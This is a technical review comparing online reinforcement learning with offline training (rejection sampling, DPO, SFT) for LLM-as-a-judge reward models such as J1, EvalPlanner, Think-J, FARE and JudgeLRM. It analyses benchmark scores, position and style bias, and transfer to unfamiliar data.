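| Graded HelpSteer2 judge | RL after distillation | HelpSteer2 1.8, HelpSteer3 3.5, RewardBench 1.3, RM-Bench 0.4 | Base model, prompt, apparently the pairs | Output length |
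| DeepSeek-GRM | RL after rejection sampling | RewardBench 1.5, RMB 2.0 | Base model | Possibly the training data |
| Safety classifier, explanation first | RL after SFT | 2.2 (F1) | Base model, 2 million examples | Practice in explaining first |
| Safety classifier, category first | RL after SFT | 0.4 (F1) | Base model, 2 million examples | None known |
| Writing-style judge | RL after distillation | News 7.7, mixed 6.9, new genres 10.1 | Base model, source of pairs | SFT baseline had only one pass |
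| Qwen3 judges of gpt-oss-120b's scores | Distillation before RL | 4B 0.8, 8B 3.4 (alpha) | Base model, source of labels | Labeller's own reasoning |
| Writing-style judge | Distillation before RL | News 10.1, mixed 10.4, new genres 12.1 | Base model, source of pairs | Larger teacher's rationales |

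## Online reinforcement learning against offline training on the same verdict labels

Rejection sampling and DPO train a judge on its own rationales, sorted by whether their verdicts match the labels. If online RL still beats them, the gain can't come from reasoning before the verdict or from a teacher's knowledge, so the main candidate is RL's use of new samples drawn from the judge as it trains. Few comparisons fully isolate this difference, because many offline recipes refresh their samples once or twice and some use a second model to write part of the text.

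### Offline judges before J1

Developers were training judges on the judges' own rationales before online RL became common. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues sampled rationales from a judge, fine-tuned on the correct ones, and repeated the process with samples from the improved judge. Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model, according to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Van Phung and colleagues used both offline methods, training one version of their judge by SFT on its own correct rationales and another by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

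In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used both SFT and DPO to train a judge called EvalPlanner. It writes a plan for assessing the answers, carries it out, and then gives its verdict. In one example, a user supplies a sentence about a pub and asks for only the pub's name and type. The judge plans to check that each answer gives both attributes, with values that match the text, and includes nothing else. Answer A also lists the location and price range, so the judge picks answer B.

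Saha and colleagues built 17,588 preference pairs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 4,141 from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Training had three steps:

1. They took 5,000 pairs and sampled 5 plans for each, then 8 executions of each plan, 4 in each order of the two answers. This gave 40 rationales per pair. They fine-tuned the original model on one correct rationale per pair.
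2. They ran DPO on correct and incorrect rationales from the same samples.
3. They sampled 40 new rationales for each of the other 16,700 or so pairs, using the judge from step 2, and ran DPO again.

EvalPlanner therefore refreshes its samples once. Saha and colleagues found that this worked better than a single round of DPO on all the pairs.

The two outputs in each DPO pair share a plan and differ only in its execution. If *z* is the plan and *e* is everything after it, then

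> log π(*z*, *e* | *q*) = log π(*z* | *q*) + log π(*e* | *z*, *q*)

The standard DPO loss depends on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, so the term for a plan they share cancels. The loss trains the judge to carry out plans but gives no direct signal about which plans to write. GRPO trains on every token of an output, including any planning, and would have this advantage even if both methods used equally fresh samples.

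### J1 and EvalPlanner on the same kind of data

Whitehouse and colleagues designed J1 partly to test online RL against EvalPlanner's offline training, and four of EvalPlanner's five authors also worked on J1. J1 starts from instruction-tuned Llama models of the same sizes as EvalPlanner's and uses about 22,000 synthetic pairs from the same two sources. It uses GRPO without a supervised judging stage first, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

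J1 samples 5 outputs per input and trains on each pair in both orders, so one pass over the data produces 10 rationales per pair. It would need four passes to match EvalPlanner's 40. J1's rationales come from a more recent version of the model than EvalPlanner's, but there aren't necessarily more of them.

The table includes one new test set, FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues created. Its 205 pairs test whether a judge notices when an answer breaks explicit constraints, such as a word limit. FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench scores are position-consistent accuracy, so gains on them can come partly from the judge changing its verdict less often when the answers swap places. The average counts the two PPE sets as one benchmark, and differences in the average are calculated before rounding.

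| Test set | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Difference | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 4.8 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 52.8 | 59.2 | 6.4 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 2.7 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 2.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 0.6 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 11.8 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 3.4 |
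| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3.0 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 3.9 |
| Average | 56.2 | 61.8 | 5.7 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 1.8 |

At 8B, J1's lead exceeds the significance threshold for separate samples on every test set except FollowBenchEval, where the threshold is nearly 10 points. At 70B, only its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness exceeds the threshold. That lead would still be significant, though narrowly, even if the judges always got all five pairs for a prompt right or all five wrong.

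Of the five question sources in PPE Correctness, J1 has its largest lead on MATH at both model sizes, by 11.0 points for the 8B judges and 4.3 points for the 70B judges. MATH also supplied training prompts for both methods. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the 70B judges differ by only 0.6 points.

The untrained Llama models average 48.3 at 8B and 64.3 at 70B, so offline training achieves 58% of J1's improvement at 8B and 83% at 70B.

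The 70B comparison is probably fairer than the 8B one, because the 8B baseline, EvalPlanner, may be weaker than it needed to be. Saha and colleagues developed the EvalPlanner recipe on 70B models, and its 8B results come from the J1 paper. EvalPlanner 8B scores 0.9 to 2.1 points lower than the untrained Llama model on PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. For J1, by contrast, Whitehouse and colleagues tried four KL penalty weights at 8B and kept the best.

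### What J1 and EvalPlanner do not hold equal

The two sets of pairs may not be identical. In one version of the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues say they adopt EvalPlanner's training data. In a later version, they refer to "the same data distribution" when describing the method and "the same data" when reporting results. They count about 5,000 MATH pairs, while Saha and colleagues count 4,141. A difference this small is unlikely to explain the 8B gap, but it could matter for the smaller gaps at 70B.

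The prompts also differ, since J1's prompt calls for thinking but doesn't require a separate plan. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training another 8B judge with an EvalPlanner-style prompt. It averaged 62.2 across the five benchmarks, slightly more than the judge trained with J1's usual prompt, so the prompt can't account for the 8B gap.

Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's checkpoints using RewardBench itself, which favors J1 on that benchmark. Saha and colleagues chose EvalPlanner's checkpoints using 300 held-out synthetic pairs, each presented in both orders. The 70B J1 judge still scores half a point below EvalPlanner on RewardBench.

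The comparison between J1 and EvalPlanner doesn't control for compute either. J1 alternates between generating text and updating the model throughout training, and its 70B run used 64 A100 GPUs. EvalPlanner generates its rationales in two large batches and trains for at most 1,000 steps.

### How far scores move when the training signal stays the same

Sampling thresholds don't account for variation between training runs. Whitehouse and colleagues report a spread of ±0.1 points for the 70B judge on PPE Correctness, but they measured it by running one trained judge with eight random seeds. Retraining the judge could change its scores much more.

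One of their ablations gives a rough idea of how much. It added a negative reward for wrong verdicts to the reward of 1 for right ones. GRPO's advantages don't change when a two-valued reward is shifted or rescaled, so the two 8B judges should have received the same training signal, but their scores differ.

| Reward | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
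|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for right verdicts | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| The same, with a penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Change | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.6 | +2.9 | −6.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the penalty slightly lowers scores. If the training signal was the same, the 1.3-point drop in the five-benchmark average shows how much scores can vary by chance. That drop is not much smaller than J1's 1.8-point lead over EvalPlanner at 70B.

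This reading assumes that the group's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, that the two runs share all other settings, and that no other reward is active. It also assumes that outputs with no readable verdict earn the same reward as wrong verdicts in both runs.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose the judge produces three right outputs, one wrong output and one with no readable verdict. With rewards of 1 for right outputs and 0 for the others, the advantages are +0.82 for each right output and −1.22 for each of the other two. These advantages stay the same if the wrong and unreadable outputs both get −1. But if the wrong output gets −1 and the unreadable one gets 0, the advantages become +0.75 for each right output, −1.75 for the wrong one and −0.50 for the unreadable one. The penalty for wrong outputs would then weaken the training signal against unreadable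 ones, and some of the drop could be a real effect.

Some of the change in scores is also sampling error in the test sets. The 6.3-point drop on FollowBenchEval is only 13 of 205 pairs. This doesn't invalidate the comparison with EvalPlanner, because those differences contain sampling error too.

For a broader check, the table below covers eight 8B versions of J1 that differ in reward, prompt, output format or regularization.

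| Test set | EvalPlanner 8B | Lowest of eight J1 judges | Highest of eight J1 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 52.8 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 39.4 | 44.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 41.0 | 50.2 |

All eight versions of J1 beat EvalPlanner on the first five test sets, so J1's lead at 8B doesn't depend on one lucky run. The size of the lead is less certain, because the main J1 judge has the highest RM-Bench score of the eight. The other seven average 71.4, which would reduce the lead on RM-Bench from 5.3 points to 3.3. Whitehouse and colleagues' ablations use 8B judges, so the results don't show how much a 70B judge would vary.

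### Think-J: one judge, offline and online

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared offline and online RL in *Think-J*. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 707 rationales from DeepSeek-R1. These examples came from 10,000 preference pairs, which they filtered for difficulty, variety and accurate labels. They then trained each judge offline or online on HelpSteer2-Preference, the same dataset that Hong and colleagues used.

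The offline method needs a second model, called a critic, which receives the opposite verdict to the judge's and writes a rationale supporting it. Whichever of the two outputs has the right verdict is treated as the better one. Training combines the DPO loss on both outputs with an SFT loss on the better one. A preference pair can therefore contribute to training even if the judge would always get it right.

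The online method is GRPO with eight outputs per input. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.5 for bad formatting. The paper also describes a reward term for how strongly the judge prefers an answer, but the 7B judge did best without it.

An earlier version of *Think-J* (2025) includes another offline judge, whose better and worse rationales were sampled without the critic. Comparing this judge with the online one comes closest to testing old samples against fresh ones. The table shows RewardBench scores.

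| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the 707 rationales only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Offline, sampled rationales | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Offline, critic, DPO loss only | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Offline, critic, DPO and SFT losses | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Online, PPO | 73.2 | 79.8 |

GRPO beats the offline judges with sampled rationales by 2.9 and 3.6 points, both above the threshold of about 1.9 points at this accuracy. Against the best offline judges, its lead falls to 0.9 and 2.0 points, and only the 2.0-point lead, with Qwen, is above the threshold. Most of the Qwen lead comes from hard chat and safety, where GRPO is 4.4 and 2.4 points ahead. On reasoning, the offline judge is ahead by 0.1 points.

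Better offline data thus closes between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gap to GRPO. However, this improvement relies on a critic that was trained to write rationales from DeepSeek-R1's examples and is given the verdict it has to justify.

Learning from wrong outputs helped more than learning online. The rejection-sampling judges were trained only on the correct rationales from the critic-based data. For Llama, the best offline method scored 8.4 points higher than rejection sampling, and GRPO scored 0.9 points higher than the best offline method. Rejection sampling on the full dataset did no better than SFT on the first 707 rationales.

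The 70B Llama judges show a similar pattern on RewardBench. The Self-Taught Evaluator, trained by rejection sampling, scores 90.0. EvalPlanner scores 93.8 with DPO, and J1 scores 93.3 with GRPO. EvalPlanner reuses the Self-Taught Evaluator's WildChat answers but also adds mathematics pairs and a planning step, so its 3.8-point gain may not be due to DPO alone.

The choice of online algorithm matters even more. PPO, an older RL algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the group average. With Llama, the judge trained with PPO scored 10.9 points below the one trained with GRPO and 3.3 points below the judge it started from. Huang and colleagues attribute PPO's low score to the second network, which they say makes training less stable.

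### When offline training wins in Think-J

Which method scores higher also depends on the supervised stage. Without the 707 rationales, the Llama judge scored 79.1 with offline training and 80.8 with GRPO. The earlier version of *Think-J* also reports results for fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's full rationales. The group normally removed the first part of each rationale because they were very long. With the full rationales, offline training scored 81.4 and GRPO 78.7.

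The researchers take this as a sign that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a general judge more accurate. Another possible cause is the 3,072-token output limit during GRPO. A judge that has learned to write very long rationales may reach the limit before giving a verdict, which the offline method wouldn't penalize in the same way.

Refreshing the samples should help if stale samples are the main weakness of offline training. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of offline training, with new judge outputs in each round. On HelpSteer2-Preference, the Llama judge scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2. On HH-RLHF, a noisier set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 77.3 to 78.4 and then 78.9. This gain of 1.6 points is below the threshold of about 2.1 at this accuracy. Their best judge on HH-RLHF scored 81.1 and was probably trained with GRPO, since that score is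 higher than those of all three offline rounds.

GRPO used much more compute than offline training. It made ten passes over the data and generated eight outputs per pair each time, for a total of 80 per pair. One round of offline training generates two outputs per pair, one from the judge and one from the critic, and makes two training passes over them. Even three offline rounds use far less generated text than GRPO, so these results don't show which method is better with equal compute.

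Qwen also did well without rationales. Answer-only SFT on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 83.5, slightly above the best offline judge and 1.8 points below GRPO. Llama scored only 54.6 after the same training. Its accuracy was below 50% in three of the four categories, which is worse than guessing, so the run may have failed or produced many unreadable verdicts.

The paper reports identical Qwen results for PPO and rejection sampling in all four categories. Two different judges are very unlikely to match exactly, so at least one of these numbers is probably a copying error. The Llama results are therefore the better evidence on both methods.

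### Rejection sampling at a much larger scale

J1 and EvalPlanner share data sources, and the Think-J judges share both data and starting models. Other work mostly compares finished judges from different projects. The most prominent example in favor of supervised training is FARE, a family of judges from Salesforce.

Xu and colleagues collected 2.5 million training samples, whereas J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs. About a third of the samples are preference pairs. The rest ask the judge to score an answer, check whether it is correct, or find the wrong step in a solution. For each sample, the current judge generated four outputs. The researchers kept one correct output at random, or dropped the sample if there was none, and fine-tuned the judge on the selected outputs.

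This method is closer to online RL than the name "supervised fine-tuning" suggests. The 8B judge processes 50,000 samples at a time, so it refreshes its outputs about 50 times over the full dataset. The 20B judge processes 250,000 at a time and refreshes about 10 times. Each round continues training from the latest judge, unlike in the Self-Taught Evaluator. Compared with RL, the method mainly lacks updates on wrong outputs and a refresh at every step.

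The finished judges beat J1 at both sizes, but they also started from stronger models. Each cell below gives the score before and after judge training.

| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 32.3 → 42.0 | 54.7 → 59.2 | 54.0 → 73.4 |
| FARE-8B | 48.3 → 55.7 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 78.1 → 79.2 |
| J1 70B | 48.6 → 60.0 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 69.5 → 82.7 |
| FARE-20B | 59.4 → 64.3 | 71.7 → 74.4 | 89.9 → 90.5 |

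FARE-20B leads J1 70B by 7.8 points on RM-Bench, but its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, was already 7.2 points ahead of J1 70B. On JudgeBench, gpt-oss-20B was within a point of J1 70B before FARE training. J1 improved more than FARE on all three test sets at both sizes, although a weaker starting model has more room to improve. FARE-8B's starting model had already gone through a round of SFT on judging outputs from a 32B model, so the table leaves out part of FARE-8B's gain.

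Xu and colleagues trained their judge with rejection sampling, largely because RL is expensive and hard to scale to millions of samples. Their judge competes with the best RL judges of its time, but they did not train an RL judge on the same data, so their results don't show that RL would have done worse from the same starting point.

FARE-8B does worse when it writes a critique first, averaging 66.0 over five pairwise test sets compared with 69.2 when it answers immediately. By design, 40% of its training examples had no critique. After SFT, the safety classifier from Lin and colleagues also did worse when it explained first, but GRPO reversed that. It is unknown whether GRPO would do the same for FARE-8B. FARE-20B started from a model that already reasoned before answering. Skipping all reasoning lowered its pairwise average by only 0.5 points but cut its score on finding errors in mathematical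 solutions from 84.4 to 73.3.

Comparisons between finished models can depend heavily on the benchmark. The 32B version of RISE-Judge, trained with SFT and then DPO, scores 92.7 on RewardBench in Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison, while RM-R1, trained with distillation and GRPO, scores 91.4. On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues list RISE-Judge at 46.9 and RM-R1 at 54.3. The two projects used different training data, and the RM-R1 judge in the JudgeBench comparison started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

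## Robustness to answer order, style and unfamiliar data

Two judges with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may change its verdict when the answers swap places, while another consistently picks the longer answer. Either may also be accurate only on data similar to its training pairs. RL could help with some of these weaknesses and not others, so each needs its own test.

### How to measure each kind of robustness

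Researchers test whether answer order affects a judge by showing it every pair in both orders. They then measure its position-consistent accuracy or its flip rate, the share of pairs on which it prefers a different answer after the swap. Some studies report net bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from one half. Net bias misses flips that cancel out. Suppose a judge flips on 30 of 100 pairs. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 15 of those pairs and whichever comes second on the other 15, its net bias is zero. If it picks whichever comes first on all 30, it chooses the first answer in 130 of 200 verdicts, for a net bias of 0.15. For a judge that never declares ties, net bias can't exceed half the flip rate.

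*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures net bias for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions. Net bias ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B declares no ties, it must change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the answer order is swapped. Gemini's low net bias does not rule out frequent changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs when the answers were close in quality.

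Tests of style change how answers are presented but keep their substance fixed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took human-labelled pairs and added an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or an invented citation. They drew 500 pairs for each of 12 biases and used a strong model to remove pairs in which the change had reversed the correct verdict. In one example, a plain answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while a wrong answer cites an invented reference book for the opposite. The benchmark counts an error as bias only if the judge was right before the change, so that inability to answer the question isn't mistaken for bias.

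The useful experiments on unfamiliar data train SFT and RL judges on the same preference pairs and test both on prompts or labels from a different source.

### Swapping the answers in J1 and EvalPlanner

Whitehouse and colleagues tested three ways of training their 8B J1 judge. One version saw each pair in a single random order. The standard version saw both orders and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The third version earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, with the untrained Llama model and the DPO-trained EvalPlanner for comparison.

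| 8B judge | Position-consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| J1, one order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1, both orders, rewarded separately | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9 | 28.7 |

EvalPlanner flips least often, so online RL on correctness produced a less stable judge than offline training did. But EvalPlanner's stability is of little use here, because it gives the same verdict in both orders on about 74% of pairs and is right on only half of those, unless many of the rest had no readable verdict. The standard J1 judge is right on 62% of the pairs where it doesn't flip, which is why it can flip more often and still have slightly higher position-consistent accuracy.

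Showing J1 both orders during training made almost no difference to its flip rate on this benchmark. Switching to a stricter reward cut the rate by 8.1 points and raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8, well above the threshold of about 2.7 points that applies if errors cluster completely within prompts. The judge became more consistent, but its accuracy in either order did not improve. It was 59.2% and 58.4% in the two orders with the standard reward, and 58.4% and 58.2% with the stricter one.

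Formatting may account for part of the 4.8-point gain. The accuracies in each order imply that the standard judge was right in exactly one order on 39.4% of pairs, but its flip rate is only 36.8%. In the other 2.6% of pairs, one of the two outputs probably had no readable verdict. For the judge with the stricter reward, the two figures are almost identical, so fewer unreadable outputs could explain up to about half of the gain.

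The pattern on JudgeBench is different.

| 8B judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Position-consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4 | 42.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, one order per pair | 48.3 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, both orders, rewarded separately | 63.1 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both orders | 52.3 | 64.6 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

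Training on both orders seems to help here, and the stricter reward adds little, but with 350 pairs either difference could be due to chance. J1's lead over EvalPlanner is also much wider here than on PPE Correctness, with EvalPlanner's position-consistent accuracy at 30.2.

The stricter reward did not remove position bias on JudgeBench. The standard judge is 11.7 points more accurate in the original order, while the judge trained with the stricter reward is 12.3 points more accurate in the reversed order. The bias seems to have changed direction without getting weaker. J1 also prompts the judge to avoid position bias, but that evidently isn't enough.

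### Why a reward for correctness can leave order bias in place

Suppose that, on some kind of pair, a judge picks the better answer with probability *p* + *b* when that answer comes first and *p* − *b* when it comes second. Training shows both orders equally often, so the average reward is

> ½(*p* + *b*) + ½(*p* − *b*) = *p*

The bias *b* cancels. If the judge earns a reward only for being right in both orders, the average is instead

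> (*p* + *b*)(*p* − *b*) = *p*² − *b*²

and any bias lowers it. The next table compares two judges with the same 60% average accuracy under these rewards. It also includes the functions of *p* that GRPO and log-likelihood training increase, according to the analysis by Davis and Recht, averaged over the two orders.

| What training increases | Right 60% of the time in either order | Right 90% when the better answer is first, 30% when second |
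|---|---|---|
| Average reward, *p* | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, 2 arcsin √*p* | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Log-likelihood, log *p* | −0.51 | −0.65 |
| Reward for being right in both orders | 0.36 | 0.27 |

GRPO slightly favours the biased judge whenever average accuracy is above 50%, while log-likelihood, which answer-only SFT increases, favours the consistent one. On this narrow point, SFT with both orders has a better objective than RL with an ordinary correctness reward.

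For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is right on every sample when a pair is shown in one order and wrong on every sample in the other. All the samples in each group then get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't correct the bias. All of these objectives remove order bias if the judge learns to be right every time, so the problem is limited to pairs it can't yet judge reliably.

A judge that scores answers one at a time can't be affected by their order. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge from the same preference pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. It beat the pairwise judge on position-consistent accuracy but gave more ties. On PPE Correctness, the 70B version scored 65.0, compared with 72.9 for the pairwise judge when it saw the answers in a single order. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised its result to 74.8, slightly above the 73.7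 the pairwise judge reached with a majority vote over 32 verdicts.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) also uses RL, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of GRPO that directly targets sensitivity to the order of the options. Position-consistent accuracy on MT-Bench was 58.0% for the untrained model with reasoning and 69.3% for the trained model, which answered without reasoning first. So a judge can learn to be consistent without writing a rationale. But because this comparison is with an untrained model, we can't tell from it whether SFT on reordered pairs would have worked as well.

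### Other RL judges under swapping

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the consistency of their 7B JudgeLRM on the JudgeLM test data.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Flips favouring the first answer | Flips favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, scores first | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 77.1% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 84.5% | 5.4% | 10.1% |

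RL raised consistency by 7.4 points over the untrained model, far more than sampling error could explain. The whole gain comes from fewer flips towards the first answer. Flips towards the second stayed at about 10%, so the judge is now biased towards the second answer, by slightly more than the untrained model was biased towards the first.

The table omits the SFT judge that Chen, Hu and colleagues trained on the same data, so it can't isolate the effect of the training method. JudgeLM is a poor substitute because it started from a different model. Its label also matches that of the scores-first judge in Zhu and colleagues' small experiment, which was trained on only 3,500 items.

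Reasoning alone could produce a gain of this size. When Jayarao and colleagues switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode without changing its weights, its consistency when the answer order was swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. On hard chat, where the answers are difficult to tell apart, consistency rose from 72.8% to 80.0%.

RL judges can also be very sensitive to answer order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, an RL-trained judge, scores 75.8 or 29.6 on the instruction-following part of PPE, depending on the order of the answers. The average is 52.7, barely better than guessing, so most of its verdicts on that set depend on position. A 7B version of RM-R1 scores 81.8 or 69.9 on another instruction-following test, again depending on order. The paper's own judge is stable across orders, and its RL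 training randomizes the answer order when collecting rewards.

### The Sage comparison

Sage, a benchmark that Feng, Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, has 650 questions with six answers each. This makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge compares every pair in both orders. Sage measures inconsistency as the share of pairs on which the second verdict isn't the exact reverse of the first. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

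The study includes two families of judge built on the same Qwen2.5 models. M-Prometheus learned by SFT and JudgeLRM by RL.

| Judge | Inconsistency, easy | Inconsistency, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| M-Prometheus-3B, SFT | 0.245 | 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B, RL | 0.515 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 0.429 | 0.815 |
| M-Prometheus-7B, SFT | 0.213 | 0.528 |
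| JudgeLRM-7B, RL | 0.369 | 0.643 |

On easy pairs, M-Prometheus-3B was less than half as inconsistent as its base model, while JudgeLRM-3B was about as inconsistent as its own. On hard pairs, JudgeLRM-3B was more inconsistent than its base model. A judge that chose at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would have an inconsistency of 0.667, the highest possible without position bias. JudgeLRM-3B and both untrained models exceed this on hard pairs, which shows that they favor one position.

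These results don't show that SFT is more robust in general, because the two judges were trained on different data. M-Prometheus was trained on 480,000 multilingual examples of scoring and comparison, and JudgeLRM on 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. Feng and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM's result to biases in its dataset, and suggest that the 3B model was too weak to avoid learning them. SFT judges also differ a great deal from one another. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, another SFT judge in the study, reduced inconsistency on easy pairs by only 8% relative to its base model.

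The test format probably hurt JudgeLRM too. Sage requires an explanation followed by a letter indicating that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie, but JudgeLRM was trained to reason and then give two scores from 1 to 10. In the format it was trained on, the 7B judge was inconsistent on only 15.5% of pairs from JudgeLM's own test questions. Ties also complicate the measure, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent.

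For comparison, when a different person judged each order, human verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. A judge that disagrees with itself on a third of the hard pairs is therefore about as inconsistent as two different human annotators.

### Length and style

RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, but only the three hard ones, which pair a plainer good answer with a more elaborate bad one, show whether a judge can resist style. In three others the answers match in style, and in the last three the good answer is also the more elaborate. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer and guessed when styles matched would score 50% overall but zero on the hard comparisons.

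Whitehouse and colleagues report only the total over all nine. J1's 5.3-point lead over EvalPlanner at 8B could therefore come from better resistance to style or from better detection of errors when styles match. Either could also explain the 2.8 points that RL and extra data added to RM-R1's distilled judge on this benchmark.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on J1's data, starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. It writes no rationale and learns by maximum likelihood, without RL.

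| Test set | Scalar reward model | J1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 51.1 | 58.5 |
| FollowBenchEval | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The paper's column headings for RM-Bench and JudgeBench appear to be swapped, since J1 scores 73.4 on RM-Bench everywhere else. The table here corrects this. The supervised model matches J1 on RM-Bench, the only benchmark that deliberately varies style, so RL and reasoning together brought no measurable benefit there. J1's largest lead is on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers contain subtle errors of fact or logic.

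Jayarao and colleagues tested length more directly by having another model pad the wrong answer in RewardBench items with checkable answers. Qwen3-4B scored 73.9% on these items with thinking off and 83.5% with thinking on. Thinking also raised the score by 5.2 points when they inserted a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, and by 5.4 points when they attached a demographic identity to one of the answers. An RL judge that reasons should therefore resist such manipulations better than an SFT judge that answers immediately, even if RL only taught it to reason first.

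How an RL-trained judge treats style depends on the training pairs, since the reward reinforces any shortcut that predicts the labels. Zhou, Huang and colleagues add pairs in which the worse answer has the feature that tends to bias the judge, so a judge relying on that feature loses the reward. They report that RL on such pairs substantially reduced bias while largely preserving general accuracy. For scalar judges, which can't sample rationales, they used the same kind of pairs with a supervised contrastive loss. Bias fell there too, which suggests that much of the reduction comes from the pairs rather than from RL.

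### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

JudgeLRM offers the clearest transfer test with matched training pairs. The table compares the SFT and RL judges' agreement scores with those of the untrained models.

| Model | Test set | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | JudgeLM (familiar) | 72.3 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| 3B | PandaLM (unfamiliar) | 68.5 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| 7B | JudgeLM (familiar) | 76.9 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
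| 7B | PandaLM (unfamiliar) | 64.0 | 73.6 | 78.3 |

The 3B results are what one would expect if SFT memorizes and RL generalizes. SFT and RL each add about 11 points on familiar data, but on PandaLM SFT adds only 2.1 points and RL adds 9.2. The 7B results fit much less well, because SFT adds more on PandaLM (9.6 points) than on familiar data (5.2). RL still does better on both, though reasoning before the verdict could again explain its lead.

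If RL generally transfers better, its lead should also be larger on unfamiliar data in other experiments. The next table shows its lead on familiar and unfamiliar data. For J1 and EvalPlanner, the familiar data are the MATH questions in PPE Correctness, since both judges were trained on MATH prompts. The unfamiliar data are the other four sources, which cover science, general knowledge, code and instruction following.

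| Comparison | RL's lead, more familiar data | RL's lead, less familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM against SFT, 3B | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| JudgeLRM against SFT, 7B | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Writing-style judge, before and after RL | 7.3 (new authors) | 10.1 (new genres) |
| Binary HelpSteer2 judge, before and after RL | 6.7 | 0.9 (average of three sets) |
| Graded HelpSteer2 judge, before and after RL | 1.8 | 1.7 (average of three sets) |
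| J1 against EvalPlanner, 8B | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| J1 against EvalPlanner, 70B | 4.3 | 2.2 |

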